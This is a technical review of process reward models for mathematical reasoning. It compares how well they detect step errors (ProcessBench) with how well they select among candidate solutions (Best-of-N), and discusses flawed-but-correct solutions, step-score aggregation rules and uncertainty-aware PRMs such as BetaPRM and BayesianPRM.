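| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
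|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, public *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language-model judge, Qwen's own data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

In the last three rows, the PRMs that detect step errors better are worse at selection. But selection accuracy varies by only 1.0 point, while F1 varies by 16.4. The paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs, so the one-point difference could be partly chance. All four PRMs did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%.

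Most of the Monte Carlo PRM's 1.0-point average lead over the human-labeled PRM comes from one benchmark. On Minerva Math, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the Monte Carlo PRM scored 41.9% and the human-labeled one 37.1%. Without this benchmark, the average lead shrinks to about 0.4 points. On OlympiadBench, which supplies problems for both tests, the human-labeled PRM was far better at finding mistakes (an F1 of 50.7 against 19.4) but only 0.4 points better at selection. It is safer to conclude that large differences in step judgment barely affected selection than that better step judgment harmed it.

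The human-labeled data differ from the rest in more than their labels. PRM800K is less than a third of the size of Qwen's own 860,000-solution set and consists of GPT-4 solutions to MATH problems, most of which reach a wrong answer. Qwen models wrote the solutions in the larger set, so those solutions are more like the candidates in the selection test. This similarity could help the Monte Carlo PRM at selection regardless of the quality of its labels.

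Comparing the Monte Carlo labels with the judge's labels avoids this problem, because both cover the same 860,000 solutions. Compared with the Monte Carlo labels, the judge's labels raised F1 by 6.4 points and lowered selection accuracy by 0.6 points. The aggregation rule does not explain the drop, since multiplying step scores suits the judge's labels better than the Monte Carlo labels.

### Why an accurate PRM can lose

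Zhang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. A PRM that detects the wrong step gives such a solution a low score, and a candidate with a wrong answer may then rank first. In the tank example, the PRM correctly gave a low score to crossing out the 6 in 16/64, but this lowered the rank of the only candidate with the right answer.

An ideal PRM would rarely suffer from this. Suppose it recognises every wrong step. A solution without a wrong step nearly always has the right answer: while building ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found exceptions in under 1% of cases. The ideal PRM therefore picks a right answer whenever at least one candidate is sound, and it can lose only when every candidate with the right answer is flawed. If a problem has k such candidates, and each is flawed with probability q independently of the others, the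 chance that all of them are flawed is

$$P(\text{all flawed}) = q^{k}$$

When Zhang and colleagues checked right-answer solutions to Omni-MATH problems by hand, 43.4% contained a wrong step. At that rate (q = 0.434), the chance that every right-answer candidate contains a wrong step is 43% with one such candidate, 19% with two and 4% with four. With several candidates, the real chance is probably higher, because solutions to the same problem tend to share the same flaw. The conflict between finding wrong steps and selecting right answers should therefore matter most on hard problems, where few candidates are right. Real PRMs can select wrong answers more often than these figures suggest, since they also overrate some wrong solutions.

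A second explanation is that ProcessBench compares each step score with a fixed threshold, whereas Best-of-N compares candidates for the same problem with one another. The Monte Carlo PRM flagged a mistake in 58.7% of OlympiadBench solutions that had none, compared with 2.9% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. Monte Carlo labels reflect the chance of eventual success, which is low for most solutions to a hard problem. Scores that are too low cause false alarms and reduce F1, but they don't harm selection if all eight candidates' scores are too low by the same amount.

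### How often do PRMs catch flawed but correct solutions?

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a correct final answer and a wrong step: 7 from GSM8K, 94 from MATH, 161 from OlympiadBench and 259 from Omni-MATH. Zhang and colleagues report how often each PRM located the mistake. Their average gives the 7 GSM8K cases as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH, so the table below pools all 521. Its last column shows how often a PRM gave its lowest score to the final step of a solution in the Best-of-8 test.

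| PRM | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy | Flawed but correct solutions caught | Lowest score on final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 69.3 | 66% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 67.6 | 56% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 64.9 | 33% | 26.8% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 64.8 | 17% | 42.2% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | 64.2 | 18% | 30.9% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 64.2 | 14% | 44.5% |
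| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 31.3 | 62.0 | 21% | 52.9% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 31.2 | 61.6 | 21% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 28.9 | 64.3 | 4% | 9.8% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 64.2 | 10% | 9.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 64.9 | 12% | 17.3% |

Only two PRMs, the Qwen team's final releases, caught more than half, and the other nine caught between 4% and 33%. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing these mistakes inflates Best-of-N results, because a PRM gets full credit for selecting a solution with a right answer even if it missed a mistake in the steps. That credit is fair if the aim is a right answer, but it is weak evidence of how well the PRM checks reasoning.

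### When a PRM works like an ORM

The last column of the table shows how often each PRM's lowest step score falls on the final step. When it does, the minimum rule returns that step's score, and the PRM works much like an ORM for that solution. A very low final score has a similar influence under the product rule. If the lowest score fell at random, it would land on the final step of a seven-step solution 14% of the time. For four of the PRMs, it landed there more than 40% of the time.

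Zhang and colleagues call this a shift from process to outcome assessment and attribute it to developers optimising their PRMs for Best-of-N. A simpler explanation for the two EurusPRM models is that they are implicit PRMs, which derive their step scores from a model trained on outcome labels.

The rest of the table fits the claim less well. The four PRMs with the highest shares were not especially good at selection, with accuracies between 61.6% and 64.8%, so optimising for Best-of-N brought them no visible benefit. The two PRMs with the lowest shares, about 9% and 10%, were among the worst at finding mistakes. Two PRMs whose labels came from the *Math-Shepherd* method had shares of 44.5% and 9.8%, so the type of label does not determine the share. The share shows which step decides the ranking, but a separate test is needed to show how well the PRM judges the earlier steps.

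### The same eleven PRMs suggest the opposite

The comparison of label types makes step judgment and selection look like rivals, but the table of eleven PRMs suggests that they improve together. With x for F1 and y for Best-of-8 accuracy, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}} = \frac{340.5}{\sqrt{3486 \times 47.5}} \approx 0.84$$

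The approximate 95% interval for the correlation is 0.48 to 0.96, but most of the correlation comes from two models. Without Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and its 72-billion-parameter version, r falls to 0.33, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.81. Seven of the remaining nine PRMs have selection accuracies between 64.2% and 64.9%, although their F1 scores range from 26.6 to 56.5.

The Qwen team repeated the selection test with a stronger generator and with more samples, and the pattern was the same each time.

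| Selection test | r, all eleven PRMs | r, without the two strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 8 solutions by the 7B generator | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| 8 solutions by the 72B generator | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 64 solutions by the 7B generator | 0.69 | 0.39 |

These rows are not independent evidence, because they use the same PRMs and the same F1 scores, and their benchmarks overlap.

The two strongest PRMs also differ from the others in their training data, which included only solutions for which Monte Carlo labels and a judge agreed on the first mistake. One of the two is also far larger than any other PRM in the table. Better data and greater size could improve both step judgment and selection, even if neither ability affects the other.

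The test with 64 candidates includes a counterexample. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, the ORM whose step-level F1 was only 38.9, had the highest selection accuracy of all the verifiers, at 60.5% against 59.2% for the best PRM. Its lead comes from four problems in AIME 2024, a 30-problem American competition that counts for a sixth of the average. On the other five benchmarks, the PRM leads by 66.3% to 65.3%. Even so, a verifier that was poor at locating mistakes selected about as well as the best step-error detector in the comparison.

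### How can both patterns hold?

A straight line fitted to the eleven PRMs rises by 0.98 points of selection accuracy for every ten points of F1. Individual PRMs typically lie about 1.3 points above or below the line, so the effect of a 40- or 50-point difference in F1 is visible despite the scatter, but the effect of a ten-point difference is not. The line predicts a gain of 1.6 points in selection accuracy from moving from Monte Carlo to human labels. The observed loss of 1.0 is not surprising given the scatter, especially since the training solutions also changed.

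Experiments that change one ingredient at a time support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues, for example, varied the cut-off for Monte Carlo labels. The usual hard label has a cut-off of 0. With a cut-off of 7/8, all eight completions must succeed, so many sound steps on hard problems are labelled "wrong". Raising the cut-off from 0 to 7/8 lowered F1 from 40.2 to 29.5 and selection accuracy from 65.5% to 64.4%. Across the eight cut-offs tested, the correlation between F1 and selection accuracy was 0.87. Here, worse labels clearly damaged both abilities, but selection accuracy lost only about a tenth as many points as F1.

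The team also measured the effect of filtering the data for agreement between the judge and the Monte Carlo labels.

| Training data | F1 before and after filtering | Best-of-8 before and after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 860,000 solutions, hard labels | 40.1 → 46.3 | 65.9 → 65.7 |
| 3 million solutions, soft labels | 40.2 → 49.3 | 65.4 → 65.4 |
| 3 million solutions, hard labels | 40.2 → 66.5 | 65.4 → 67.2 |

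Gains of six and nine points in F1 had no clear effect on selection. A gain of 26 points raised selection accuracy by 1.8 points, which moved the PRM from below the majority vote to above it. This is the best evidence that better step judgment can help selection, because the generator, the candidates and the source of the training data all stayed the same.

How a verifier turns its step judgments into a ranking can matter as much as their quality. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model the team prompted to act as a judge, had an F1 of 71.5, close to the 73.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. When the team ranked solutions by the share of steps that QwQ judged correct, its selection accuracy was 65.3%, below the majority vote. When QwQ instead compared solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament, its accuracy rose to 67.6%, the same as the PRM's. The likely problem with the first method is ties. If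 the judge finds no mistake in five of the eight solutions, all five tie with a perfect score. ProcessBench requires only these correct-or-incorrect verdicts, but selection often depends on small differences in confidence.

Judging steps may be more useful in tasks other than selection. Xu and colleagues tested vision-language models and found that the ability to judge steps was more closely related to how well a model guided a step-by-step search than to how well it selected among finished answers. In a search, the verifier has to judge partial solutions that do not yet have a final answer.

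### How common are flawed but correct solutions?

The ProcessBench annotations of solutions by twelve open models showed that, in mathematics, solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps become more common as problems get harder. If such solutions were rare, the conflict between step judgment and selection would hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues later annotated a random sample of right-answer solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the model that generated solutions in most of their selection tests.

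| Share of right-answer solutions with a wrong step | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve open models | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 5.1% | 11.9% | 27.4% | 43.4% |

The specialised mathematics model did somewhat better than the group on the three harder sets. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference on AIME problems. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct reached the right answer, its solution was flawed less often than that of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general model almost fifty times its size. The Llama model more often skipped essential steps or relied on unjustified assumptions. In one solution, for example, a model assumed three values of an unknown function and still reached the right answer.

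*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* seems to contradict these rates. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, answers and reasoning rarely differed in correctness. But when models compared two responses and chose the one people preferred, their critiques were flawed 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. The paper attributes the contrast to the number of possible answers. A judge guessing between two options is right half the time, whereas a random guess at a mathematical answer is almost always wrong.

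This explanation accounts well for the difference between the two tasks, but a large number of possible answers does not prevent flawed solutions. Answers to Omni-MATH problems are hard to guess, yet about half of the solutions that reached the right answer contained a wrong step. A model can notice a pattern in small cases, or assume the result it was supposed to prove, and get the right answer without a valid argument. MATH is also easier than the olympiad sets, so a low rate of such solutions on MATH-500 is weak evidence about harder problems.

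Different methods of judging could explain part of the remaining gap on MATH. Human annotators produced the rates in the table, while the MATH-500 result relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared each solution with a reference. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) suspect in *ScalePRM* that seeing a reference answer biases a judge towards accepting flawed steps when the final answer is right. Their PRMs reached an F1 of 66.4 when trained on labels from a judge that saw the answer, and 67.5 when the judge didn't see it. But the judge without the answer checked each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. When it checked only once, the F1 was 63.9, so on balance the reference answer helped.

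Model judges also make many mistakes. On engineering problems, *EngTrace* (2025) had an expert check 15 errors that a model judge reported in correct answers, and only 7 were real. Even with an automatic arithmetic check, the judge found just 36% of the flawed steps in such answers. A model judge's estimates can therefore be too high or too low, and human annotation is more reliable.

The rate also depends on how flawed reasoning is defined. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 solutions with correct answers (6.6%) scored 3 or less on the paper's own measure of process quality. This rate is not directly comparable with those in the table, because a low score for the whole process is a different criterion from a single wrong step.

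Stronger models have not removed the problem, because researchers now test them on harder questions. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studied right answers by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on olympiad problems and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Automated judges classified 31% of the right answers in mathematics as reached by an invalid shortcut. After a correction based on blind labels by experts with doctorates, the estimate was about 37% for mathematics, 22% for physics and 38% for chemistry. The rate in the experts' mathematics sample was higher, at 45.9%, because the researchers had chosen more suspicious solutions for it.

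### Can current verifiers detect them?

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, built a benchmark for this question from college-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. In a first sample covering 2,500 problems, annotators found that 17% of responses had the right answer but a flawed derivation. For the benchmark itself, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged each candidate solution eight times, and the team kept only solutions on which its verdicts differed. Experts then labeled 2,530 of these difficult cases.

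A verifier receives the problem, the reference answer and the solution. Outcome accuracy is how often it correctly judges whether the final answer is right. Overall accuracy is how often it correctly judges whether the answer is right and the derivation is sound. The last column below covers only solutions with a correct answer but a flawed derivation, and the team published these results for fewer verifiers.

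| Verifier | Outcome accuracy | Overall accuracy | Flawed but correct solutions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7% | 73.3% | 4.7% |
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 88.2% | 74.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8% | 77.3% | 29.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.0% | 79.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0% | 81.6% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 90.2% | 88.1% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 91.5% | 88.6% | – |

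CompassVerifier and GPT-5 are only 1.5 points apart in outcome accuracy but almost 15 points apart in overall accuracy. CompassVerifier is designed to compare a final answer with a reference, so its low detection rate is not surprising. The general-purpose models did much better, and for the strongest reasoning models, outcome accuracy and overall accuracy were nearly equal.

All these rates come from unusually difficult cases. GPT-OSS-120B's 45.9% also depends partly on how the solutions were selected, because the team had removed every solution that this model judged the same way all eight times. Its detection rate could be quite different on ordinary solutions.

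A similar pattern appears among models that judge software agents. In *AgentProcessBench*, models that judge steps more accurately also tend to predict the final outcome more accurately (correlation 0.81), but some models with similar outcome accuracy differ markedly in step accuracy.

### What a user loses when only the final answer counts

A user who needs only a number, such as the answer to a competition problem, loses little. A student who wants to learn from the solution, or an engineer who will reuse the derivation with different inputs, needs the steps to be right too. For them, the relevant measure is the share of problems on which the selected solution has the right answer and no wrong step:

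$$\text{sound selection} = \text{selection accuracy} \times (1 - \text{share of selected right answers with a flaw})$$

On OlympiadBench, majority voting was right on 44.4% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on 48.1%, a difference of 3.7 points. Suppose that 27.4% of the right-answer solutions from voting contain a wrong step, the rate that the Qwen annotators found for this generator. Voting would then select a solution with a right answer and no wrong steps on 32.2% of problems. The PRM would do so on 34.9% if its right-answer selections were flawed at the same rate, and on 41.5% if they were flawed at half that rate. In the second case, its advantage over voting would be more than nine points. The actual rate for the PRM's selections is unknown because Zhang and colleagues annotated randomly chosen right-answer solutions, not the ones their PRMs selected.

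Two verifiers can also have similar selection accuracy but differ greatly in how well they detect flawed solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd differ by only 0.6 points on Best-of-8. ProcessBench has 521 solutions that reach the correct answer but contain a wrong step. The PRM800K model identified 174 of them as flawed, and the Math-Shepherd model identified 19.

Sampling more solutions does not close the gap between reaching the right answer and reasoning correctly. Wang, Yang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM, to select AIME solutions from pools of up to 256. Accuracy generally rose with N, whether judged by final answer or by human inspection of the solution, but the gap between the two measures remained. The gap was larger for pass@N, which counts a problem as solved even if the only right answer came from a flawed solution. Pass@N lost much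 of its lead over Best-of-N when human inspection replaced answer matching. Some of the apparent room for improvement from better verifiers therefore comes from solutions that a careful user would reject.

The loss can also affect training, because developers often train models on solutions selected by their final answers. Wang, Guo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning and compared a reward for right answers with one that also required a sound derivation. The stricter reward raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 43.2% to 47.1%, although accuracy on one of them, SuperGPQA, fell by almost ten points.

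## How should step scores be combined into one score?

The best rule depends on what the step scores mean. If they estimate whether each step is correct, it makes sense to multiply them or take the lowest. If they estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, the last score already covers the whole solution. In published tests, changing the rule usually moves selection accuracy by one or two points. That is similar in size to the 1.4 points by which the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM beat majority voting.

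### What each rule assumes

For a solution of T steps with scores $r_1, \dots, r_T$, these are the common rules:

| Rule | Solution score | What a step score should mean |
|---|---|---|
| Product | $r_1 r_2 \cdots r_T$ | Probability that the step is correct, if all earlier steps are |
| Minimum | $\min_t r_t$ | Soundness of the step, where the weakest step decides |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$ | Quality of the step, where good steps can offset a bad one |
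| Last step | $r_T$ | Forecast for the whole solution, based on everything so far |
| Mean of the last n steps | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=T-n+1}^{T} r_t$ | The same forecast, with noise that averaging reduces |

Multiplying the step scores has the clearest justification. The probability that a solution contains no wrong step equals the probability that step 1 is correct, times the probability that step 2 is correct if step 1 is, and so on. This works even if the steps aren't independent, as long as the scores are accurate probabilities.

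The mean can hide a serious mistake. If one of 20 steps scores 0 and the others score 1, the mean is still 0.95, while the product and the minimum are both 0.

Multiplication doesn't work for some step scores. An implicit PRM's step rewards can be negative, and the product of two negative rewards is positive. In its Best-of-N tests, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the step scores of PRMs trained as correct-or-incorrect classifiers and takes the minimum step score for PRMs with other real-valued scores.

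### Two solutions of different lengths

Suppose a PRM scores two solutions to the same problem. The short one has step scores of 0.99, 0.80 and 0.95. The long one has 0.94, 0.95, 0.93, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90.

| Rule | Short solution | Long solution | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.752 | 0.646 | Short |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.90 | Long |
| Mean | 0.913 | 0.930 | Long |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.90 | Short |
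| Mean of the last two steps | 0.875 | 0.910 | Long |

The product of the step scores favors shorter solutions because they have fewer factors below 1. It can select a shorter solution even when every step of a longer one scores higher. For example, twenty steps at 0.98 have a product of 0.98^20 ≈ 0.67, and five steps at 0.95 have a product of 0.95^5 ≈ 0.77, so the product selects the five-step solution. The minimum, the mean and the last step's score all select the twenty-step solution.

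If the scores are accurate probabilities, this preference for fewer steps is right, since twenty small risks of error add up to more than five slightly larger ones. It becomes a bias if the PRM rarely scores even an obviously sound step above 0.98, because each extra step then usually lowers the combined score by at least 2%. A generator that writes the same argument in smaller steps would get a lower score.

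The geometric mean, the T-th root of the product, removes this dependence on length. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) compares the product with the geometric mean by omitting material from a candidate solution, rescoring the edited version and checking whether the selection changes. The selection changed more often with the product in all 14 combinations of PRM and benchmark. According to the paper, a changed selection does not by itself prove that the reasoning got worse.

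Taking the minimum step score also penalizes longer solutions, though less visibly. If a PRM wrongly gives a low score to 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, then 10% of sound five-step solutions and 33% of sound twenty-step solutions will contain at least one such error. Lee and colleagues prove a related result about errors that grow with length, which is relevant to subjects outside mathematics.

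No single rule was best in every test on other PRMs. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares the product, minimum, mean and maximum. The maximum did poorly, as expected, since one good step is little evidence that the others are good. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the paper adopts the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. In *Grounding the Score* (2026), which concerns questions about images, the geometric mean was the best or nearly the best of five rules for choosing among eight candidates. A user can also combine any of these rules with voting. In *SCAN*, weighting each solution's vote by its minimum or last step score worked better than returning the solution with the highest minimum.

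### Correctness scores and value scores

Zhang and colleagues found that the best rule depends on the source of the step labels. For PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, they report that selecting by the last score worked much better than selecting by the product or the minimum. For PRMs trained on labels from humans or from a language-model judge, the product and the minimum worked better than the last score.

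Their explanation is that human and judge labels record whether a step is correct, whereas Monte Carlo labels reflect value, the chance of eventual success. A value score already takes the earlier steps into account, so multiplying value scores counts the same uncertainty several times. A low early value may also mean only that the outcome was still uncertain.

For example, suppose one solution takes an approach that the generator often gets wrong, but completes it successfully. Its step values are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.95. Another solution starts with a more familiar approach, but its final answer is uncertain. Its values are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The minimum and the product both select the second solution, even though the PRM's final estimate is higher for the first. The last score selects the first.

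With correctness scores, by contrast, using only the last score can miss an earlier mistake. The last step may follow validly from that mistake, so a PRM that judges only whether each step follows from the previous ones may give it a high score. The minimum and the product still reflect the low score of the mistaken step.

Published results for individual PRMs support the finding less clearly than the explanation suggests. The table shows Best-of-8 accuracy (%), averaged over seven benchmarks, for two generators, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its 72B version. "Filtered" means Monte Carlo labels and a judge agreed on the first mistake.

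| PRM | Step labels | 7B: last | 7B: product | 7B: minimum | 72B: last | 72B: product | 72B: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 68.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 66.6 | 69.4 | 67.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
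| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Filtered | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Filtered | 68.5 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 70.6 |

The human-labeled PRM and the filtered PRMs followed the predicted pattern with the 7B generator, and mostly followed it with the 72B generator. But the last score was best for only one of the four Monte Carlo PRMs with the 7B generator, and for none of them with the 72B generator.

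Much of this comes from MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions on which the last score often did badly. With the 72B generator, RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B reached 67.1% using the last score and 83.4% using the product. The final step of a multiple-choice solution may contain little more than the chosen option, leaving the PRM little to judge. On the other six benchmarks, with the 7B generator, the last score was best for three of the four Monte Carlo PRMs, by up to 1.0 point.

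Even so, the pattern is not reliable enough to justify choosing a rule by label type alone. On a separate group of Chinese benchmarks with the 7B generator, taking the last score was the worst rule for all four Monte Carlo PRMs. It is safer to compare the rules on held-out problems of the same format, with solutions from the same generator.

The largest differences occurred for EurusPRM, a pair of implicit PRMs. With the 7B generator, using the last step's score was 3.7 and 4.1 points worse than using the minimum. This is probably because an implicit PRM's step reward measures the change that step causes, so the last step's reward leaves out everything the earlier steps contributed.

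### When the last steps are enough

At the last step, a Monte Carlo PRM predicts the same thing as an ORM, since its label there is whether the final answer is right. If selecting by this score alone works best, the step labels may still have helped, because they trained the model on unfinished solutions. But the selection does not directly use the scores for earlier steps, so good Best-of-N accuracy is not evidence that those scores are accurate. A fair test of what the step labels contributed would compare the PRM with an ORM trained from the same base model on the same solutions.

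In the tank example, the last-step rule selects candidate C and returns the correct 3/4, whereas the minimum and the product select D and return 2/3. The last-step rule gets the right answer because it ignores the PRM's accurate judgment that C's first step was invalid. Zhang and colleagues note that using a PRM this way departs from its original purpose. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a recent paper, still uses the last step's score for Best-of-N.

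Tu and colleagues had their vision-language judges score each step from 1 to 5. They then compared averaging the scores of the last one, two, four or eight steps, or of all steps, on the benchmarks MMStar and MathVista. Averaging the last two or four worked best. Accuracy with the last two was 0.41 points higher on MMStar and 0.57 points higher on MathVista than with the final step alone.

These gains correspond to about six questions on each full benchmark, and the team compared the values of n on the same questions it used to report the gains. The gains could also come from breaking ties. If judges give whole-number scores, the last step's score has only five possible values, so many candidates will tie. The average of two steps has nine possible values, which breaks some of those ties. A PRM with continuous scores would not benefit in this way.

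*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compared using the last step's score with using the product of all step scores for uPRM, a PRM trained without step labels or answer keys. uPRM learns from the probabilities that a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" markers after each step. Its training treats the product of the step scores as the probability that a solution has no wrong step, so the product should work well.

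The two rules performed nearly equally, however. With eight candidates, their averages over three mathematics benchmarks differed by at most 0.2 points for three of the four generators. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the weakest generator, the last score reached 24.7% and the product 23.7%. Even this difference may be due to chance, because results for single benchmarks often varied by about a point between training runs. The PRM is prompted to treat every step after a mistake as incorrect, so the last score can reflect earlier mistakes, which may explain the near tie.

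Another option is to combine the step scores with a separate outcome score, giving each a weight. This raises the question of when the two kinds of score contain different information.

### Discounting uncertain steps

The rules so far treat a score of 0.8 the same way however reliable it is. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with BetaPRM, which estimates how reliable each score is. It learns from Monte Carlo labels based on 16 completions per step. These labels are noisy. If a step's true success rate is 0.5, the share of successful completions has a standard error of 0.125.

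An ordinary PRM learns to predict this share as a single number. BetaPRM instead predicts a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the possible values between 0 and 1. The distribution has a mean $\mu_t$, which serves as the usual step score, and a concentration $\kappa_t$, which is higher when the distribution is narrower. With $\alpha = \mu_t \kappa_t$ and $\beta = (1-\mu_t)\kappa_t$, the predicted probability of K successes in N completions is

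$$P(K) = \binom{N}{K}\,\frac{B(K+\alpha,\; N-K+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where B is the Beta function. Training raises the probability of the observed counts. A narrow distribution in the wrong place gives the observed count a very low probability, so the model has a reason to be confident only where it tends to be accurate. An added penalty, proportional to $|\mu_t - K/N|\,\kappa_t$, further discourages confidence where the mean disagrees with the observed share.

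The standard deviation of the distribution measures the uncertainty of a step score:

$$\sigma_t = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_t(1-\mu_t)}{\kappa_t+1}}$$

For a mean of 0.8, a concentration of 3 gives a standard deviation of 0.20, and a concentration of 63 gives 0.05. The standard deviation measures the PRM's uncertainty about a solution's chance of success, so it can be small even when the estimated chance is 50%.

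To select a solution, BetaPRM takes the mean step score and subtracts a penalty for the share of uncertain steps:

$$S = \bar{\mu} - \lambda\,\frac{u}{T}$$

Here $\bar{\mu}$ is the mean step score, u is the number of steps whose standard deviation exceeds a cut-off τ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 0.5, a five-step solution with a mean of 0.85 and two uncertain steps gets 0.85 − 0.5 × 2/5 = 0.65, so it loses to a solution with a mean of 0.75 and no uncertain steps.

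Li and colleagues trained BetaPRM and a standard PRM from each of four vision-language models. Every PRM selected from the same 16 solutions per problem, which were generated by InternVL2.5-8B. The standard PRM ranked solutions by mean step score. The table shows the gain in selection accuracy over the standard PRM, in points, averaged over four benchmarks. It also shows F1 for detecting wrong steps on VisualProcessBench, which has human labels for each step.

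| Base model of the PRM | Selection gain | Step-error F1, standard | Step-error F1, BetaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | +1.29 | 61.90 | 61.90 |
| InternVL3-8B | +1.46 | 60.69 | 61.85 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | +3.37 | 61.54 | 60.97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +2.66 | 62.23 | 62.91 |

Selection improved for every base model, while step-error detection stayed about the same. The largest selection gain came with a slight drop in F1. A PRM can therefore get better at selection without getting better at finding wrong steps, if it learns which of its high scores are unreliable.

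It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the uncertainty penalty. The main comparison has no version that ranks solutions by BetaPRM's mean alone, so better means could explain part of the gain. BetaPRM also had a tuning advantage, because the team chose λ and τ from 15 combinations and the standard PRM had no such settings. For InternVL2.5-8B, removing the added training penalty lowered accuracy by 1.02 points, but accuracy was still 2.35 points higher than with the standard PRM.

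Another experiment compared ways of estimating uncertainty in a procedure that also decides when to stop sampling. Average accuracies were about two points higher with BetaPRM's learned uncertainty than with a standard PRM that used $\sqrt{\mu_t(1-\mu_t)}$ as its uncertainty. This is evidence that the learned estimate helps, though the two versions also differ in their step scores.

### Allowing for a different generator

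A value score applies to a particular generator. If a strong model completed the solutions during labeling, the PRM learns that model's chances of success and may overrate an unfinished solution by a weaker one. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate this problem from ordinary prediction error. Let r be the PRM's score, $q^{\text{label}}$ the true value for the model that made the labels, and $q^{\text{test}}$ the true value for the generator in use. Then

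$$r - q^{\text{test}} = \left(r - q^{\text{label}}\right) + \left(q^{\text{label}} - q^{\text{test}}\right)$$

The first bracket is the PRM's own error, and the second is the error from changing the generator. If the true value is 0.8 for the labeling model and 0.5 for the new generator, even a PRM that is perfect for the labeling model overestimates by 0.3.

Their method, BayesianPRM, uses 20 small scoring networks on top of one shared language model. For each step, another network, trained on held-out data, gives each of the 20 scores $r_m$ a weight $w_m$ according to how reliable it is likely to be. BayesianPRM then shifts weight towards the lower scores:

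$$\tilde r = \frac{\sum_m w_m\, e^{-r_m/\beta_2}\, r_m}{\sum_m w_m\, e^{-r_m/\beta_2}}$$

The team set β₂ to 0.05. At this value, combining only two equally weighted scores, 0.9 and 0.8, gives 0.81 instead of their ordinary average of 0.85. The solution's score is the mean of these adjusted step scores.

With 16 candidates from InternVL3-8B, BayesianPRM averaged 56.50% over four benchmarks. BetaPRM reached 55.65%, a standard PRM 54.96% and majority voting 54.32%. An ablation shows where the gain comes from:

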